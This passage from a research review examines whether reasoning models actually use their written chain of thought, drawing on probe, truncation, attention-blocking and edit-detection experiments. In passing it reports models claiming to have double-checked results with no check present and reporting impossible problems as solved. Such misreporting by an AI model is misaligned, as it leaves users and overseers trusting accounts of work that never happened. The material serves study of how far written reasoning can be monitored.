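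An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the inserted mistake or corrected it as it continued. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to examine the model's internal computation and tell these cases apart.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers when the sums were easier or the model was larger. These 2023 models wrote about four sentences of reasoning, far less than current reasoning models write.

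### Answers that are readable before the text states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the model's eventual answer at each point in much longer chains. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, a harder part of the graduate-level science set.

The researchers compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe that read the model's activations at all the tokens so far. The second was a forced answer, where they cut the chain off and had the model choose an option immediately. In the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the first model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't reveal one. They scored all three methods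 against the answer the first model eventually gave, whether or not it was right.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, while the text reader matched it only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

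To measure the difference, the researchers compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain. A result of 0.4 means that the reader gained roughly 40 percentage points more than the probe, because the probe started far ahead. A result near zero means that the text and the activations revealed the answer at about the same rate.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
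| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Difficulty explains much of this pattern. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, so a capable model can often find the answer in its first pass through the question, while GPQA-Diamond requires several dependent steps. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the final answers to the same MMLU-Redux questions tended to be harder to read at the start. The split between the two benchmarks is less clean for GPT-OSS-120B, which still shows a sizeable gap on GPQA-Diamond.

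One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed to a different option at about the same point.

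The gap doesn't show that the model had already settled on its answer when it wrote the early steps. The text reader had to reply "N/A" until the chain indicated an answer, so a model that weighed all four options before choosing would also produce a gap. And a probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting a first guess that the model then checks. On easy questions the first guess is usually right, so a real check will usually confirm it.

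### Blocking the written carry

A more direct test is to remove a written step and see whether the result changes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) did this with addition, where the necessary intermediate results are known. He used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, saved at successive stages of its training.

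Suppose the model is adding 3,478 and 2,156. It writes that 8 + 6 = 14, so it puts down 4 and carries 1, and then that 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. Dalton left the text unchanged but stopped all later tokens from attending to chosen lines. Blocking only the second line reduced accuracy only slightly more than blocking a random line, perhaps because the model could redo the tens column using the carry from the first line. He therefore blocked both lines and compared the result with blocking a random pair. The table shows how often each version reached the right total.

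| | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing blocked** | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| **Random pair blocked** | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| **Carry pair blocked** | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

The written carry clearly affects what follows, but blocking it also made the models get digits in other columns wrong, so blocking did more than remove one carry. The experiment is also small. Dalton describes 51 problems, but every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 28, which would make the difference between the two kinds of blocking seven problems for the final version. He didn't change a written carry from 1 to 0 to see whether the digit in the next column changed to match, which would be the closest equivalent of Lanham and colleagues' inserted mistakes.

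Another of Dalton's experiments shows more directly that written reasoning can override the answer a model could have given without it. On 100 easier sums, the first and last versions got 99% and 98% right when they answered directly, but 89% and 95% after reading their own complete reasoning. On ten sums that both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, the first version had written reasoning that ended in a wrong total. When he gave each version this reasoning up to just before the final answer, the first repeated the wrong total all ten times and the last seven times.

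These models were using reasoning they didn't need. But by the end of a chain, the wrong digits may already be written, so a model can copy the total without following the steps.

Interrupting the reasoning did even more harm. When Dalton cut the same two versions' own chains at two-thirds of their length and asked for the answer, they got only 19% and 17% right, on sums they could nearly always do directly. An unfinished calculation probably pushes the model towards some partial result. Dalton therefore argues that reading an answer early in a chain doesn't show that the model has settled on it. His evidence comes from a small model doing addition, though, and in Boppana and colleagues' experiments on large models, forced answers to easy questions were already accurate near the start of the reasoning.

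### Needing the steps and using them

A model needs written steps on a question if its reasoning gain there is positive, and it uses them if changing their text changes the answer. Dalton's model used steps it didn't need. Lanham and colleagues' model seems to have neither needed nor used them on most of the easy science questions, while DeepSeek-R1 appears to have both needed and used them on GPQA-Diamond. The same model's chain of thought can therefore be a real computation on some questions and largely for show on others.

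Recent accuracy measurements fit this division. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested five open-weight models with 4 to about 20 billion parameters. Thinking raised their average accuracy by 29 to 45 percentage points on mathematics and science, but by only 3 to 8 points on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two tests of factual reliability.

Newer commercial models also depend on reasoning when a problem has enough steps. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of a set of linear equation systems with reasoning turned off and 99.4% with reasoning at the maximum. On a set of deep puzzles, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to 98.1%, and that of Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 rose from 69.9% to 100%. If the models didn't use the reasoning to solve these problems, turning it off shouldn't have lowered their scores so much.

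These figures don't show how much of a long chain a model needs, and it might write three hundred lines when three would do. They do show why no conclusion about visible reasoning can hold for every model, since a larger model can find the answer to a question within its layers while a smaller one has to write out the steps.

### What models do when they have to answer

A model that relies on its reasoning steps has to write them before the answer. Training on problems with checkable answers seems to encourage this order. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with its starting version on 1,324 competition problems. The trained model often gave a much lower probability to words that announce a conclusion too soon, such as "So, the roots are:" before any roots have been derived. This observation comes from reading examples, and the paper doesn't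 count how often it happened. A model could also learn to put the steps first because doing so raises the reward, without representing why the order matters.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut off reasoning models at different points and inserted the marker that ends the thinking block, to make them write a final answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, often gave the answer first and then wrote out reasoning for it, which came too late to help the answer. The researchers suggest that the model was still following its training to write reasoning, even when it had nothing left to work out.

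Larger models behaved more sensibly. When the researchers cut the models' reasoning short on hard competition mathematics and programming problems, the models continued it in their final answers, making them up to ten times longer than usual. When the researchers also opened a code block so that the model had to start writing the solution, it often reasoned in the comments. We would expect this from a model that treats its steps as necessary, although a model might also just continue an unfinished text in the same style.

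*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* gives a reason to doubt that models keep reasoning after a forced stop only because they need to. When stopped early, Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of further reasoning in nearly half of its answers, while GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. Yet going without reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on mathematics and science by 44 points, compared with 33 for Qwen3.5-4B. The count of further reasoning relied on thinking markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm", so it could have missed reasoning written in a plainer style.

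Wu and colleagues inserted "Please answer faster" into unfinished reasoning and left the model free to continue. Accuracy barely changed on easy problems, but on hard ones Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes stopped almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A model that recognised how much it still had to work out could have shortened its remaining steps or ignored the request.

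None of these experiments counted how often a model writes that it can't answer reliably without working. The evidence on that is anecdotal, such as the forum experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on long multiplications. The closest measurement comes from Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, in which the same model often reasoned in words when told to write only filler. That is a kind of objection, but it doesn't warn the user that a direct answer would have been unreliable.

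Models seem to give up unreliable answers more easily. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, when a user pushed a different answer, models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. With maximum reasoning, neither Claude-Sonnet-5 nor GPT-5.6-Luna adopted the user's answer in any of 1,196 conversations. The models may have some sense of when they lack a worked-out answer. They may also just be easier to sway when their probabilities are spread over several options, which wouldn't require knowing what the missing steps would have contributed.

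### Claims to have checked

A chatbot may write that it has double-checked a result when the conversation contains no check. People report such cases, but no published study appears to have measured how often they happen by comparing models' claims with their complete written reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), which tested models on pairs of problems that included flawed versions. The mismatch it describes is between what a model noticed and what it reported, which isn't the same as claiming a check that never took place.

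A model could sometimes check a short answer without writing the check out, by comparing two routes to it within its layers, much as Haiku combined a rough size with a last digit. It couldn't recheck a page of dependent calculations that way. A study of models' claims to have checked their answers would therefore have to use problems whose checks need more serial steps than the model's layers allow. Otherwise, the lack of a written check wouldn't prove the claim false.

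### Edits to a model's own reasoning

If a model kept a separate record of how it had reasoned, it might notice when someone altered its chain of thought. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on four large open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They warned the models that their chains might have been edited and asked whether they had been. They edited half of the chains, so guessing would score 50%.

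With the warning, the models did only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. When told that an irrelevant step had been inserted, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or reworded step.

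Part of this failure follows from the design of the transformer. A model keeps no record of the original text outside the conversation, just as it cannot store a secret word there. It can only assess whether it would have been likely to write the text, and a plausible edit passes that test.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested implausible edits. He replaced every "the" that 19 open-weight models wrote while answering simple factual questions with an unrelated word, such as "canoe". For all 19 models, the text that followed was less predictable than in an unaltered answer, which shows that the swap affected their computation. The models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. In many replies, they gave an innocent explanation instead. When asked how many days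 there are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write something else.

The apology resembles the reasons Shkolnikov's models gave for choices the software had drawn at random. It is also a fairly reasonable guess, since typing errors are far more common in text than secret interference. Cetoli edited the answers rather than a chain of thought, so his result is only indirect evidence about reasoning.

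Models can detect edits better when the edits conflict with something they worked out from the prompt. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model answering a prompt that left the topic open correctly reported that an inserted opening about a specific topic was not its own. When researchers replaced the stored activations at the user's message with those from a prompt that had requested that topic, the model became less likely to report the insertion. The reverse replacement made it attribute its own text to someone else. The model seems to compare its answer with an intention it formed while reading the prompt. Such an intention could include the topic of a reply but is unlikely to include each step of a long calculation.

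When models don't detect an edit to their written steps, they usually build on it, as Lanham and colleagues' model did with the wrong percentage. To that extent, they treat the steps as their own working, though they can do so without judging whether the steps are necessary.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may have good reason to write another thousand tokens after a probe shows 95% confidence in an answer. If the probe is well calibrated, one in 20 answers at that level is still wrong, and further reasoning might correct some of them. The extra tokens therefore don't show that the model fails to recognize when it has finished. Goodfire, where most of the *Reasoning Theater* researchers work, makes this point in its summary of the study. It says that continuing may be rational if only accuracy matters, and that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception.

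The researchers tested what stopping would cost. They ended each chain when the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens saved on MMLU-Redux** | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| **Share of the full chain's accuracy kept there** | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| **Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond** | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| **Share of the full chain's accuracy kept there** | 100.8% | 98.2% |

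On the easier questions, then, stopping early saved about two-thirds of the tokens and lost 3 to 5% of the accuracy. That is worthwhile if tokens are expensive, but accuracy does fall. Some of the loss may come from errors by the probe that the model wouldn't have made if it had stopped and answered at the same point.

Other ways of deciding when to stop are less reliable. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* compared ten of them. On mathematics and science, two of the better ones lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3%, and another lowered it to 60.1%. For most methods, the most common failure was stopping too early, so further reasoning may still be useful even when an external rule indicates that the chain is finished.

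More reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the same experiments, after GPT-OSS-20B had reached a correct answer, later attempts from the same chain were wrong 0.8% of the time on the 2026 AIME problems and 13.3% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 20.6% on HaluEval. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since a model can give different answers from the same text. When the researchers repeated the answers at random stopping points, the reversal rate was still about 1.2 percentage points higher on average than chance would produce.

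The wording of the chains offers some support for the explanation that the model is checking its answer. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation. Such steps made up 2.0% of the total in chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. The model expresses doubt more often when its activations suggest doubt. But these expressions didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in the text doesn't reliably show when the model changes its mind.

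Long reasoning on an easy question is thus weak evidence that a model misjudges its own needs, because training that rewards correct answers without penalizing length would produce the same behaviour in a model that judged them perfectly. To distinguish these cases, researchers could stop a chain of thought when the probe's confidence is high and ask the model how likely its answer is to change. If the model predicts no change but continues anyway, it is checking its answer or following a habit. If it predicts a change in half of such cases and the answer almost never changes, it is misjudging its need for more reasoning. Researchers could also penalize each additional token and test whether the model stops sooner on questions where its answer is already settled.
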